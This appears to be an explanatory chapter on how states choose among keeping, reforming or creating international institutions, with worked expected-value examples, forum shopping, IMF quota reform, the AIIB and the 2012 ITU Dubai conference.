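An existing body yields benefits worth 6 a year. States could try to reform it at a cost of 5, with a 0.6 chance of success, and the reformed body would yield 8 a year from year 3. They could instead try to found a new treaty body at a cost of 20, with a 0.5 chance of success, and the new body would yield 10 a year from year 5. The existing body continues until the change takes effect, or for all ten years if the attempt fails. States pay for the attempt whether or not it succeeds.

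If states keep the existing body, they receive 60 over the ten years. If reform succeeds, they receive 6 a year for two years and 8 a year for the next eight, or 76 in total. If it fails, they still receive 60. The expected benefit is 0.6 × 76 + 0.4 × 60 = 69.6, and subtracting the cost of 5 leaves 64.6. The same method gives 52 for the new treaty body.

| | Keep the existing body | Attempt reform | Attempt a new treaty body |
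|---|---|---|---|
| Existing body yields 6 a year | 60 | 64.6 | 52 |
| Existing body yields 2 a year | 20 | 43.8 | 24 |
| Existing body yields 2, and reform has a 0.1 chance | 20 | 19.8 | 24 |

When the existing body works fairly well, reforming it is slightly better than leaving it alone, and creating a new one by treaty is worse than both. The new body would be the best of the three options once it was running, but states would have to wait four years for it and pay 20 in advance, with a 50% chance of getting nothing in return.

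When the existing body suits the problem badly and yields only 2, reform and creation both beat staying, and reform is much the better of the two. Creation ranks first only in the last row, where some members are likely to block reform. The new treaty is the same in the second and third rows, but states turn to it in the third because reform, the better option, has become almost unattainable. With these figures, creation ranks above reform when the chance of achieving reform falls below about 0.19.

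The last row resembles the prediction of Jupille and colleagues that states create institutions when their other choices have failed. But these states have compared all the options and picked the one with the highest total, so we can explain the outcome without assuming limited foresight.

The table leaves out what states have already spent on the existing body. That spending can affect the totals only through the other figures. For example, reform may cost 5 instead of 20 because the staff and the meeting rules are already in place. If the body's assets were all specific to its old task, reform might cost nearly as much as starting again.

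The expected gain from a new arrangement, compared with keeping the existing body, is the chance of success times the number of years the arrangement would run times the yearly improvement, minus the cost. For the treaty body in the poor-fit case, this is 0.5 × 6 × 8 − 20 = 4. The yearly improvement is 8 because the existing body yields so little. If the existing body yielded 6 a year, the improvement would be only 4, and the expected gain would become a loss of 8.

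### What an informal body adds

States could also set up an informal body without a treaty. Suppose the attempt costs 3, has a 0.8 chance of success and would yield 7 a year from year 2. In the poor-fit case its total is 53, compared with 43.8 for reform and 24 for the treaty body. Even when the existing body yields 6, the informal body's total is 64.2, almost level with reform. It would yield less per year than the treaty body, but states would get it sooner, at lower cost and with less risk of failure.

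The figures follow the argument in *Low-Cost Institutions* (Abbott and Faude 2020) that informal bodies are easier to set up because their members make no legally binding promises and follow simple procedures. Their founders can often avoid a domestic fight over ratification, and a small group can go ahead without the states that would have blocked reform elsewhere. Creation should therefore be more common than the search theory predicts.

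The growth of these bodies fits the argument. Abbott and Faude collect counts showing that, over about three decades, informal organizations of governments rose from 27 to 72, networks of national officials from 25 to 141, and international public-private partnerships from 26 to 167. States deposited 20 multilateral treaties with the United Nations between 2000 and 2010, down from about 35 in each decade of the previous half-century. These figures don't show how many of the informal bodies were created instead of a treaty, since some address problems for which nobody would have negotiated one.

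States can also change informal bodies quickly. They founded the Financial Stability Forum in 1999 so that senior financial officials could talk more openly than in formal organizations. Within about a year of the 2008 financial crisis, the G20 governments had restructured it as the Financial Stability Board.

In 2003, a group of states set up the Proliferation Security Initiative to stop shipments of weapons of mass destruction, rather than amend the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. An amendment would have needed the consent of many more states, but it might have given them authority to intercept such shipments on the high seas, which their agreement did not.

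Abbott and Faude prefer treaties in fields that need highly credible commitments, such as international trade, because informal bodies are weak at making commitments binding and enforcing them.

In the worked example, this weakness would lower the informal body's annual yield. If frequent cheating cuts that yield from 7 to 3, the body's total in the poor-fit case drops from 53 to 24.2, about the same as the treaty body's 24. An analyst choosing between them should therefore ask what members would do if they could break the rules unnoticed. Such cheating may hardly matter for a body that circulates technical advice, but it could remove most of the benefit of a limit on something profitable.

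States can also have both, with officials sharing information and experimenting in the informal body and leaving binding commitments to the treaty. But a fairly good informal body weakens the case for adding a treaty. With the original figures, states in the poor-fit case that attempted both would expect 45, 8 less than from the informal body alone, because the treaty would add less than it costs. Forgoing the treaty is sensible if the informal body really yields 7, but a mistake if governments have overestimated that yield. Abbott and Faude warn that governments sometimes choose such bodies to signal action without taking costly steps.

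### How the estimates go wrong

The totals combine the benefits and costs for all states, but each state decides based on its own share. Suppose that under the reform that raises the total from 60 to 64.6, three of the four members gain 3 each and the fourth loses 4.4. If the body requires consensus, the fourth member can block the reform even though it would benefit the group as a whole.

The other three could pay it 5 to agree and still share a gain of 4, just as the laundry could pay the factory. But they would have to agree on how to divide the payment, and a government that expects compensation has a reason to exaggerate its loss. Keohane notes that sovereignty in effect puts the burden of cross-border harm on those who suffer it. The states worst affected by a problem may therefore also have to pay for the solution, and they cannot always afford to.

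Costs also fall unevenly within governments. A minister may see ratification as a cost, while members of parliament see it as their chance to have a say. Abbott and Faude point out that officials gain influence by taking part in informal bodies and so have a reason to favour them. An estimate of these costs therefore deserves some suspicion if it comes from a ministry that would hold a seat in the proposed body.

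The chance of success is probably the hardest figure to estimate, and advocates of each option will supply their own estimates. It helps to calculate the lowest chance at which an attempt is worth making. In the poor-fit case, the new treaty is better than the existing body if its chance of success is above about 42 percent. When the existing body yields 6, the threshold rises to about 83 percent. Officials may be able to agree that a difficult treaty's chance is below 83 percent even if they can't agree on an exact number.

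The example also treats each option's prospects as independent, which they seldom are. The states that block reform may refuse to join a new treaty. If their absence cuts the treaty body's yield from 10 to 8, its total in the poor-fit case drops from 24 to 18, and states would do better to keep the existing body. A failed attempt may also do damage, for example if governments stop funding the old body while they negotiate its successor.

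Delay can change the result just as easily. In the poor-fit case, each year of delay reduces the new treaty's expected benefits by 4, so a single year erases its advantage over the existing body. Discounting would reduce the treaty's relative value further, because its costs come before its benefits.

Delay does more damage when the problem changes quickly. Suppose the problem changes so much within five years that later benefits no longer count. The existing body, still yielding 2 a year, is then worth 10. Attempting reform, with its original 0.6 chance of success, is worth 15.8, and the informal body is worth 23. The new treaty body is worth −6, because states would spend the full 20 for an even chance of one useful year.

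## Choosing among several existing bodies

In the worked example of costs, states had only one existing body to keep, reform or leave, but many problems fall within the mandates of several. Choosing one of them is easy compared with negotiating a treaty, but governments often disagree about which to choose, and there is no agreed hierarchy among the bodies to settle the matter. Alter and Raustiala (2018) treat this lack of hierarchy as the defining feature of a regime complex, the usual term for a set of overlapping international institutions.

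### What governments compare

A body's membership determines who has a say. Governments prefer bodies that include their allies, but rules made without the countries that cause a problem may achieve little.

The voting rule matters most to governments that expect disagreement. A state with many allies but little power does best when each state has one vote and the majority decides, while a state with few allies is safer when decisions require consensus.

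Control of the agenda can matter as much as votes. A government should find out who may submit a proposal, who chairs the meetings and when the members next meet.

The expertise of an institution's staff affects how delegates see a problem. Officials at a health agency are likely to treat a drug patent as an obstacle to treatment, while trade lawyers are likely to treat it as a right that others must respect. Ministries also specialize, so one government's health and trade ministries may take the same issue to different bodies. De Bièvre and Thomann (2010), in *Forum Shopping in the Global Intellectual Property Rights Regime*, name five international bodies that deal with patents, copyright and similar rights, and give this specialization as one reason for shopping among them.

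Procedure matters as well as legal form, because even a binding ruling is worth less if the defendant can delay the hearing. Under NAFTA, both sides had to help appoint the panel that would rule on their dispute, and in the first two cases under the general dispute procedure, this took about six months.

Finally, a ruling can set a precedent. The WTO's Appellate Body has held that panels should answer the same legal question in the same way unless they have cogent reasons not to. A WTO ruling can affect trade with every member, while a regional court's ruling mostly affects a few neighbours.

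### One issue and three rankings

Suppose old electric-car batteries have begun to catch fire in ports as traders ship them abroad for recycling. Three bodies, invented for this example, could deal with the problem.

| | Environmental agency | Trade organization | Industrial club |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 180 states | 160 states | 35 rich states |
| Voting on new rules | Majority | Consensus | Consensus |
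| Who sets the agenda | Any member may propose | Any member may propose | The chair |
| Staff | Toxicologists | Trade lawyers | Battery engineers |
| Legal force | Recommendations | Binding rules and rulings | Voluntary standards |
| Reach of a precedent | None | All 160 members | None |

A rich country that exports most of the batteries wants as few restrictions as possible. It prefers the trade organization, where it can veto new rules. If it challenged one country's import ban there and won, the precedent would discourage bans elsewhere. The club is its second choice because standards there are voluntary, and the agency is its last choice because the importing countries could outvote it.

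A poor country that receives the batteries wants exporters to take the damaged ones back. Its first choice is the agency, where it can count on the votes of other importers. Its second is the trade organization, where it has a seat and a veto, and its last is the club, which it can't join.

A third country makes fireproof containers and wants a detailed standard soon. It prefers the club because of the club's engineers. It ranks the agency second because a recommendation there would reach 180 states, and the trade organization last because an objection from any one of its 160 members could delay a standard for years.

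If the three countries voted on which forum to use, none would beat both of the others. The agency beats the trade organization by two votes to one, the trade organization beats the club, and the club beats the agency. If they first choose between the agency and the trade organization, the agency wins and then loses to the club. In each possible order, the forum left out of the first round wins, so whoever sets the order can decide the outcome.

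A small change in interests can break this circle. If the importer plans to ban the batteries and fears a binding ruling against the ban, it might rank the trade organization last. The club would then beat both other forums, even though the importer has no seat there.

Governments seldom vote on which forum to use. Each of these countries would more likely submit a proposal to the forum it prefers among those that would accept it, and traders could end up with several sets of battery rules.

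### How far a precedent reaches

Members of a regional trade agreement can often bring a complaint to its tribunal, bring it to the WTO, or let the matter drop. Busch (2007), in *Overlapping Institutions, Forum Shopping, and Dispute Settlement in International Trade*, argues that a government making this choice considers both which court is most likely to rule its way and how the ruling could affect later cases. It wants a precedent that it can use against other countries and that they can't easily use against it.

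This can be written as a simple sum:

value of filing = gain from this case + gain from later cases it could bring − loss from later cases others could bring against it

Suppose a government would gain 10 from winning a case at either the WTO or a regional court. A WTO precedent would help it bring further cases worth 8 but expose it to cases in which it would lose 3, for a total of 15. A regional precedent would add 1 and subtract 1, for a total of 10, so the government should go to the WTO.

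Now suppose the government itself has many measures like the one it is challenging, so that a WTO precedent would expose it to losses of 14. The WTO total falls to 4, and the regional court becomes the better choice. If the losses were 20 at the WTO and 12 in the regional court, the totals would be −2 and −1, and the government would do best to file in neither.

Busch examines disputes over Mexican brooms and Canadian periodicals. In 1996 the United States imposed a safeguard, a temporary barrier against imports that seriously injure a domestic industry, on broom-corn brooms. Mexico complained under NAFTA, citing both NAFTA and WTO rules, and won in 1998. The panel relied only on the NAFTA rule and said the WTO rule was the same in substance. *Choice of Jurisdiction in International Trade Disputes*, a comparison of NAFTA and the WTO, also treats the broom dispute as one that either forum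 could have heard.

The broom dispute is a useful test because the NAFTA and WTO rules were so similar. That makes Mexico's choice of NAFTA harder to explain by the content of the rules, and makes other motives more plausible, such as keeping its own freedom to use safeguards against other WTO members. But Mexico itself asked the panel to apply the WTO rules, which is odd for a government trying to avoid a WTO precedent. Mexico may have expected a NAFTA panel's reading of those rules to carry little weight at the WTO.

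The other dispute concerned split-run magazines, whose Canadian editions reused foreign articles but carried advertisements aimed at Canadians. Canada banned their import and put an 80 percent excise tax on them. The United States complained to the WTO in 1996 and won the next year. A precedent covering all WTO members would have helped the United States against other governments that protect their publishers. It also had a far weaker case under NAFTA, which exempted cultural industries, including magazines, from most of its rules. Since a government that cared only about winning this dispute would also have chosen the WTO, the case supports Busch's argument less than the broom dispute does.

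### How often states really have a choice

Some disputes can go to only one body. Mexico's complaints about American limits on its trucks and buses had to go to NAFTA because the WTO had no rules on these services. At least two other disputes that NAFTA members brought under its general procedure before 1999 also could not have gone to the WTO.

Where several forums are open, states may sort issues among them by difficulty. Davis (2009), in *Overlapping Institutions in Trade Policy*, argues that WTO rules produce this sorting by restricting the use of coercion outside the organization. The hardest trade issues end up in WTO negotiating rounds or litigation, while governments settle easier ones elsewhere. Speed of agreement is therefore a poor basis for comparing forums, since a forum that receives the hardest issues will look slow however well it works. The sorting can also weaken the main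 forum, because fewer governments have a direct stake in its talks once they have settled the easy issues elsewhere.

*Commercial complexity and institutional choice in the GATT era* (2013), a chapter by Jupille and colleagues on the decades after 1947, finds that the GATT remained at the centre of the trading system throughout. But how central it was, and how attractive the alternatives were, varied over time and between issues and groups of actors.

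This finding complicates the search theory, which starts from the focal institution and assumes that all states agree on which one it is. One government may take a problem to the GATT without considering alternatives (Use), while another compares the GATT with two rival institutions (Select). Anyone predicting the outcome should therefore ask which institution each major state would turn to first.

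### Intellectual property moves twice

States sometimes try to move a whole subject to a forum with different priorities. *The Politics of International Regime Complexity* (Alter and Meunier, 2007) distinguishes this practice, called regime shifting, from forum shopping, in which a state seeks a favourable decision on a specific problem. A state that shifts regimes wants to change the rules themselves, and may use forum shopping along the way. It may also use strategic inconsistency, deliberately creating a contradictory rule in another body to have more choice about which rule to follow.

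Negotiations over intellectual property (patents, copyright and trademarks) have moved both to and from the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), the UN's specialized agency for the subject. In the Uruguay Round of trade talks, the United States and other rich countries sought rules inside the trading system instead, where they could offer access to their markets in return and use a stronger system for settling disputes. The resulting TRIPS agreement of 1994 set high standards that members could enforce against one another. *The rise and rule of a trade-based strategy* (Sell, 2010) describes the domestic changes TRIPS required as profound and costly.

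Companies that owned patents and copyrights gained from this move, as did their home countries. Developing countries bore much of the cost, since they mostly used inventions that others owned.

Developing countries then tried to shift parts of the subject again, to bodies whose mandates and members were closer to their interests. *Regime Shifting* (Helfer, 2004) identifies four sets of these institutions, which dealt with biodiversity, plant genetic resources, public health and human rights.

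In public health, for example, developing countries encouraged the World Health Organization (WHO) to address the balance between patent protection and access to medicine. They cited the WHO's statements and rules in the WTO, and then negotiated to have exceptions from the other forums written into the trade rules. They stayed in the WTO throughout and used the other bodies to gain support for changing its rules.

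Rich countries had won a binding treaty in the first move, while developing countries gained only modestly from this second one. According to Alter and Meunier's summary of Helfer's findings, developing countries did not fundamentally relax the requirements of TRIPS. But they secured more flexibility than American and European patent owners wanted, and could better resist some of the pressure from Washington to accept stricter bilateral agreements.

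Rich countries can also use regime shifting to avoid obligations they have already accepted. Alexander Betts, writing in Alter and Meunier's collection, describes how European states set up parallel forums on migration and on people displaced within their own countries. These forums gave governments ways to keep potential refugees from reaching Europe and to treat people fleeing persecution as economic migrants. The text of the refugee convention did not change, but the governments gained at the expense of people who might have claimed protection.

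### Who benefits from overlap

Researchers disagree about whether overlap mainly helps powerful states. Daniel Drezner suggests in the same collection that it does, because nobody can keep track of so many rules without help. Rich governments, large firms and well-organized campaigners can pay for the best advice on where to take an issue and how to present it.

In *Forum Shopping before International Tribunals*, Pauwelyn and Salles (2009) think that the expense of several proceedings is often a smaller problem in international law than in domestic law, because most of the parties are governments, but that it can be a serious problem for poor countries.

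Powerful states can also choose forums where weaker ones have less protection. Emilie Hafner-Burton found that the European Parliament, which has no role in WTO talks, used its power to approve the European Union's bilateral trade agreements to attach human rights conditions to them. Partner countries negotiating alone with the Union were less able to veto these conditions. Whether this helped the weak depends on whether "the weak" means the partner governments or their citizens.

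*Competition and regime complex architecture*, a study of international education, argues that competition tends to erode the dominance of established institutions, and that powerful states use it to change the status quo. How much competition is possible depends on barriers to entry and on network effects, which make a body more valuable to each member as others join. A member's threat to leave for another body is probably less credible when nearly everyone uses the current one.

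However, Helfer's evidence shows that developing countries could win something in other forums that they had failed to win in the WTO alone. Election monitoring offers a different argument for having several bodies. Judith Kelley, also in Alter and Meunier's collection, counts 385 elections between 1975 and 2004 that at least one of 18 major organizations observed. About half had observers from two or more of these organizations. Kelley argues that if the UN had become the main monitor, fewer governments might have let observers in, because a government that distrusted the UN would have had no acceptable alternative.

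Election monitors usually agreed, and agreement among several made criticism harder to dismiss. After most monitors there declared Ukraine's 2004 presidential election rigged, pressure for a new vote grew, and the rerun led to a change of government. But some governments invited observers they expected to be friendly and used conflicting reports to justify suspect elections. These governments were often weak internationally, and the overlap among monitoring organizations helped them but harmed their own voters.

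Pratt (2018), in *Race to the Bottom*, offers a way to reconcile some of these findings. Pratt expects forum shopping to reduce policy change when institutions are substitutes, and to have a contrasting effect when they do different jobs. Suppose two development banks offer the same loan, but one requires extensive reforms and the other hardly any. Most governments will choose the second, and the first will have to relax its conditions or lose borrowers. But if the second bank lends only for roads, a government that needs money for its budget must still accept the first bank's reforms.

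Organizations can also reduce the overlap themselves. Pratt's *Deference and Hierarchy in International Regime Complexes* studies cases in which one organization accepts another's authority over an issue, for example by adopting its standard instead of writing a competing one. This lessens conflict between rules and lets the organizations divide the work.

Deference occurs regularly but is far from routine. Sixteen organizations dealing with counterterrorism deferred to one another 740 times between 1999 and 2013. On average, about 7 percent of one organization's policy documents deferred to any given other organization. Among ten organizations dealing with intellectual property, the average was under 4 percent. One would expect a lower figure where governments disagree about the rules, since a government that moved an issue to a new body to escape a rule has little reason to let that body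 adopt that rule.

A division of labour can still favour powerful states. If most organizations defer to the one those states control, the rules will be consistent but will favour them. Elsig, Kim and colleagues argue that closer links between institutions produce more hierarchical structures over time. If so, weaker states may have the most opportunities early on, before governments and officials have settled which body leads.

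The evidence suggests that overlap among institutions gives weaker states more chances to reopen a settlement but seldom enough power to overturn it. Powerful states can use the same chances and have the resources to keep trying. The cases do not show how often each side wins, because scholars chose them to illustrate how the strategies work. Alter and Meunier decline to draw a general theory from the cases, and they expect overlap to matter little when governments already agree.

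### Signs that a selection is failing

Draft rules from two bodies on the same activity are an early warning of harmful overlap, and an adviser can compare them to see whether a government could obey both. Pratt (2015), in *Regulatory Coordination and Division of Labor in International Regime Complexes*, identifies duplicated work and regulatory arbitrage as the two main problems with such overlap. In regulatory arbitrage, those subject to the rules exploit the differences between them. Two drafts are less worrying if one refers to the other or if they cover different parts of the problem.

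Organizations can also duplicate each other's operations. Stephanie Hofmann found that NATO and the European Union (EU) were both running the same kind of operation to support the African Union's mission in Darfur because several member states insisted on it. The two organizations wrote no joint reports on what they had learned. Britain wanted NATO to be Europe's main security body and France wanted the EU to be, so neither organization's staff could settle the matter.

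Conflicting rulings are more serious because no higher court can resolve them. Pauwelyn and Salles cite a dispute over Brazil's import ban on retreaded tyres. A tribunal of Mercosur, the South American trade bloc, ruled against the ban, and Brazil complied by exempting imports from Uruguay. The WTO's Appellate Body then found that this exemption made the ban discriminatory, which put Brazil in breach of WTO rules. In another case, two investment tribunals reached different conclusions about the same measures by the Czech Republic.

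Two forums can hear the same dispute without conflicting when each has a separate question to answer. When Honduras and Nicaragua disagreed over their maritime boundary, the International Court of Justice drew the line, while Honduras accepted that the WTO could deal only with the taxes Nicaragua had put on Honduran goods.

The absence of a key state can make a forum useless even if its rules are sound. Mexico brought a complaint to NAFTA about its sugar quota in the American market. According to Mexico, the United States refused to appoint panelists, and the case stalled. Mexico retaliated with a tax on imported soft drinks, which the United States challenged at the WTO and won. By 2009 the original sugar complaint was still undecided. (One of the two scholars who recount the case, Pauwelyn and Salles, had drafted a brief for the Mexican sugar industry.)

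The United States was a full member of NAFTA, so a membership list would not have revealed this problem. An adviser should also check whether a state that could lose has recently appointed panelists, sent senior officials and paid its share of the budget.

States can foresee some problems by comparing membership lists. Turkey belonged to NATO but not the European Union, while Cyprus belonged to the Union but not NATO. Each obstructed formal cooperation between them, which made it harder for other members to divide work sensibly between the two organizations.

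Pauwelyn and Salles recommend that states settle the choice of forum in their treaties, before a dispute begins. Under a NAFTA clause, a complainant that chose one forum gave up the other for the same issue. The clause could not keep the sugar dispute in one forum because Mexico and the United States were complaining about different issues, Mexico about a quota and the United States about a tax.

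## Reforming an existing body, and what happens when reform is blocked

If no existing body suits a problem under its present rules, governments can try to change one. Their chances depend on how many votes an amendment needs, who can block it and who would lose influence. Dissatisfied members also have more leverage if the others believe they might leave.

### The veto arithmetic at the IMF

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) lends to countries in financial crisis. Each of its 191 members pays in a sum called a quota, which largely determines how many votes it has. GDP makes up half of the formula that guides the quotas, but governments negotiate the final figures. They need 85 percent of the votes to change the quotas or amend the Fund's treaty.

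The United States has 16.6 percent of the votes, according to the World Inequality Database (2026). An amendment needs 85 percent, so the United States can block one even if all 190 other members agree. Any group with more than 15 percent can do the same. The other six members of the G7, a club of large rich economies, together have about 24 percent and could stop a change that the United States wanted.

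The United States would lose its veto if its share of the votes fell to 15 percent. This would happen if every other member's votes rose by about 13 percent and America's stayed the same. But that change would need 85 percent of the votes, so the United States would have to vote for it. Lowering the threshold to 80 percent would also end the veto, but the United States could block that too.

A required majority high enough to give a country a veto can also reduce that country's voting power. *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system* (2025) cites Leech's finding that the United States has much more power than its share of the votes suggests, but that this power falls steeply as the required majority rises. Leech used a power index, which measures how often a member's vote decides whether a proposal passes.

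An invented body with four members shows why. Suppose A has 40 votes, B 25, C 20 and D 15. One measure of a member's power is how often a group with enough votes to pass a proposal would fall short without that member. Under simple majority, there are 12 such cases, and A is the member in 6 of them. With a threshold of 85 votes, there are only 6, with 2 each for A, B and C. A's share of the power therefore falls from a half to a third. A can now block any proposal alone, but B and C can too, which makes it harder for A to pass its own.

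### Five years to complete an agreed reform

In December 2010, the IMF's governors approved a reform that would move more than 6 percent of quota shares to fast-growing developing economies and other underrepresented members. IISD reported that the advanced European countries also agreed to give up two seats on the Fund's executive board. A separate treaty amendment would require every board member to be elected.

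Vote shares always add up to 100 percent, so some members had to lose share for others to gain it. The reform made this easier to accept by doubling the Fund's total quotas. Suppose a member has 20 of 100 votes, the total doubles to 200, and the member receives 16 of the new votes. It now has 36 votes, but its share has fallen from 20 to 18 percent.

The reform then had to wait for the US Congress, because American law requires Congress to authorize any change to the US quota. The Atlantic Council (2022) therefore calls Congress the "de facto parliament of the Fund". The Obama administration had supported the reform, and Congress held it up by not approving it, though the Atlantic Council describes the delay as a US veto.

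Governments had agreed that the quota increases could not take effect before the board amendment, which needed American approval, and this made the delay worse. If they had kept the two separate, other members might have been able to raise their quotas earlier.

Congress approved the reform on 18 December 2015, "after protracted delay", as the People's Bank of China's *The PBC Welcomes the Ratification by the U.S. Congress* put it. The board amendment took effect on 26 January 2016, according to the IMF's *Historic Quota and Governance Reforms Become Effective* (2016). For the first time, four emerging economies (Brazil, China, India and Russia) were among the Fund's ten largest members. The United States kept its veto because it still held more than 15 percent of the votes.

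Members have made no further progress since then. The next quota review ended in 2020 without changing any shares. Nordquist and Christoph (2024), in *Governance Reform of the Bretton Woods Institutions*, expected the one after it to raise all quotas in the same proportion, which would give the Fund more money but leave every member's share unchanged. The following review is due in 2028.

### Members who can go elsewhere

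In *Renegotiating the World Order* (2017), the political scientist Phillip Lipscy compares international institutions to firms and argues that reform depends on members' outside options. In policy areas where many providers can compete, an institution has to accommodate unhappy members or lose them. Where a single provider has a large advantage, it can ignore complaints for decades without declining.

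Development aid is a competitive field, because governments, banks and charities of any size can pay for a road or a clinic. Crisis lending is better suited to one universal institution, because the lender has to monitor financial systems everywhere and find large sums at short notice, and it also gives governments political cover for imposing harsh conditions. Lipscy therefore expects the World Bank, which lends for development, to adjust its members' influence faster than the IMF, which lends in crises.

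How quickly a body adjusts voting shares can matter a great deal. Suppose a country's share of the world economy has risen from 5 to 10 percent, but it still has only 5 percent of the votes. If the body closes half the remaining gap at each review, the country will have 9.4 percent of the votes after three reviews. If the body closes only a tenth of the remaining gap each time, the country will have 6.4 percent.

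Lipscy's article *Explaining Institutional Change* (2015) tests the theory by comparing the two bodies. They have the same members and internal rules, so neither can explain why one adjusts faster. The article finds that bargaining outcomes in the two bodies diverged sharply, in the direction the theory predicts.

In the early 1980s, Japan had the world's second-largest economy, and it sought more votes, more Japanese staff and more recognition for its ideas about development at both the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund (IMF). It threatened to withhold money from both. Lipscy reports that Japan got what it wanted much faster at the World Bank than at the IMF.

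The IMF's slowness also shows in its voting figures. In *US-Japan Cooperation on the Reform of International Organizations*, Lipscy (2011) divides each G7 country's share of IMF votes by its share of world GDP from 1960 to 2004. Germany, Italy and Japan, which had lost the Second World War, still had too few votes for the size of their economies, while the United States, Britain, France and Canada had too many.

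Comparing the World Bank with the IMF rules out some rival explanations. A difference in American voting power also seems unlikely to be the explanation, since the United States had 16.05 percent of the votes in the Bank's main lending arm in April 2026, almost the same as in the Fund. But the two cases are not independent. According to the World Bank's *Dynamic Formula* (2016), the Bank's talks on shares started from the results of IMF quota reviews for much of its history, and clearly broke with this practice only in 2010. A country that did badly in the Fund's review therefore had a second chance at the Bank, whatever its outside options.

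Kaya (2015), in *Power And Global Economic Institutions*, finds that in the reforms of 2008 to 2010, Brazil, China and India turned their economic growth into votes more successfully in the IMF than in the World Bank. Kaya attributes this partly to how the two institutions are funded. The World Bank's main lending arm raises money by selling bonds, whereas the IMF depends mostly on its members' quotas. Governments with large reserves could therefore offer money that the IMF needed, especially during a financial crisis.

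A defender of Lipscy could reply that the IMF had begun to face competition by then. After the Asian financial crisis of the late 1990s, East Asian governments set up the Chiang Mai Initiative, which lets them borrow foreign currency from one another. Lipscy traces it to a widespread feeling that the IMF underrepresented Asia and had therefore imposed overly harsh conditions. This may be right, but an analyst would have to measure the competition before voting shares changed, because one could always find an outside option to explain a reform afterwards.

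Kaya's finding suggests that a member can put pressure on an institution without leaving, by withholding money that the institution can't easily replace. Leaving can also fail to get a member what it wants. In 1926, Brazil and Spain announced that they would quit the League of Nations because it planned to give Germany, but not them, a permanent seat on its Council. The League offered a lesser kind of seat. Spain eventually stayed, but Brazil left for good and never got a permanent seat.

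### The Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank

China proposed the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank (AIIB) in 2013, while the IMF reform was pending in Congress. The bank opened in January 2016 with 57 founding members, ten days before the IMF amendment took effect. This timing makes the AIIB an obvious case for testing whether states create a new institution when others block reform of an old one.

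China objected to its lack of voting power in the existing development banks and to their neglect of infrastructure (Wang and Sampson 2022, *China's Multi-Front Institutional Strategies in International Development Finance*). It put pressure on those banks from inside and built alternatives outside. Chin and Gallagher (2025), in *China and the Global Economic Order*, describe a longer progression, in which China mostly followed the rules of the IMF and the World Bank for two decades, then tried to change them, and finally made new rules elsewhere. The search theory of Jupille and colleagues would predict this order.

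However, Congress was holding up a reform of the IMF, while the AIIB does the work of the World Bank, so the delay can't by itself explain why China chose to found a development bank. Lipscy's theory offers an answer, since a government unhappy with both institutions will find it easier to compete with the World Bank, which funds roads and power plants, than with the IMF. Kaya's finding that China gained less in the World Bank than in the IMF is also consistent with this choice.

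A rival interpretation is that China wanted its own bank whatever happened in Washington. The voting figures support this. China had about 4 percent of IMF quotas before the reform. If it had received all of the roughly six percentage points due to be reallocated, it would still have had only about 10 percent, too little for a veto. In the AIIB it has more than a quarter of the votes, and the most important decisions need three-quarters, so it can block them alone. No reform that the existing institutions were considering would have given China this much control.

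Grievance also doesn't explain why some other founders, such as Britain and France, joined the AIIB, since both had more IMF votes than their economies justified. They presumably saw an advantage in belonging to the new bank, and being members of both institutions had few drawbacks.

If blocked reform was China's main reason for founding the bank, its officials should have shown little interest in the idea before the reform stalled, and should have lost interest once Congress approved the reform. Testing the first prediction would require Chinese government papers. The second cannot be tested, because the bank was about to open when Congress acted in December 2015.

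The rival reading explains more of what China did because it accounts for both the type of bank and the veto. The stalled reform probably mattered more for the bank's reception, since it gave China a good answer to anyone who asked why it did not work through the existing institutions. China has remained in those institutions. The Congressional Research Service's *China’s Role in the International Financial Institutions* (2026) still treats the IMF and the development banks as places where Washington and Beijing can cooperate and negotiate their differences. The AIIB is therefore a new institution alongside the older ones, not a replacement for them.

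### The Dubai conference of 2012

One member of the IMF can block a change that all the other members want. In 2012, a majority of members of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecommunications, agreed on a new text but could not make the others accept it.

The text was a revision of the International Telecommunication Regulations, a treaty that governs how national networks connect and work together. Governments had last revised it in Melbourne in 1988, before most people had heard of the internet. Delegates from 151 states met in Dubai in December 2012 and brought 1,275 proposals, according to the ITU's *Conference concludes in Dubai*. They argued about mobile roaming charges, fraud and quality of service, but the main dispute was whether the treaty should cover the internet.

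Governments that wanted a larger role for the ITU worried about American control because the internet's system of names and addresses depended on ICANN, an organization based in the United States. As early as 2005, UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan wrote that the United States held ultimate authority over some of the internet's core resources and that developing countries felt left out. Supporters of the new text also wanted countries to have non-discriminatory access to international networks, which would protect a state from being cut off by others.

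The opponents feared government control. DW's *New telecom rules worry US* (2012) reported that the United States and its allies said the new rules would encourage censorship. Many campaigners saw the treaty as an attempt by the ITU and its member states to take over the internet, according to the digital-rights group EDRi's *WCIT* (2012).

The two sides disagreed about whether the text covered the internet. Digital Watch's *International telecommunication regulations (WCIT-12)* explains that some people found it hard to read the disputed provisions as applying only to traditional telecommunications. The treaty's definition of telecommunication, unchanged since 1988, covers any transmission of signs, images or sounds by wire, radio or other electromagnetic systems, which, read literally, already included the internet. A government could therefore describe the revision as Use of an existing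 mandate, while its opponents saw an attempt at Change.

The talks broke down after a vote on countries' access to networks. Of the 144 delegations entitled to sign, 89 signed and 55 did not, according to Intellectual Property Watch's *WCIT Split After Split Vote On Internet Governance Resolution* (2012). The 55 included the United States, Japan and the European Union's members, but also Kenya, Costa Rica and Colombia.

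The supporters had won 62 percent of the delegations, enough for a clear victory in many organizations, but the other 55 could stay with the 1988 regulations, and they included countries with much of the world's internet industry. Fierce Wireless' *Fear and loathing at the WCIT* concluded that the conference had in effect created two international frameworks. It also noted that American ambassador Terry Kramer, who led the refusal, admitted there was a large gap between what the treaty might make possible and what was likely to happen.

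Some of the 55 governments that refused to sign were also unhappy with American control. European governments had complained about ICANN's position for years, but they thought the proposed reform was worse. Anyone counting a reform's supporters should therefore ask governments about the specific text, since many may agree that an institution needs to change and still reject every available plan. The ITU's mandate remains open to argument, and the union now also works on AI agents.

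### Telling slow reform from dead reform

A government waiting for a reform has to decide when to stop waiting. As in the earlier expected-value comparison, much depends on how likely the reform is to succeed. The government can only estimate that likelihood, but some facts help.

The prospects of a blocked reform depend partly on which step remains. By 2013 the IMF reform had completed its hardest step, because governors with 85 percent of the votes had approved it. It mainly needed approval from one legislature, whose members and leaders change at elections. A reform with no agreed text is in a much weaker position, however often its supporters meet.

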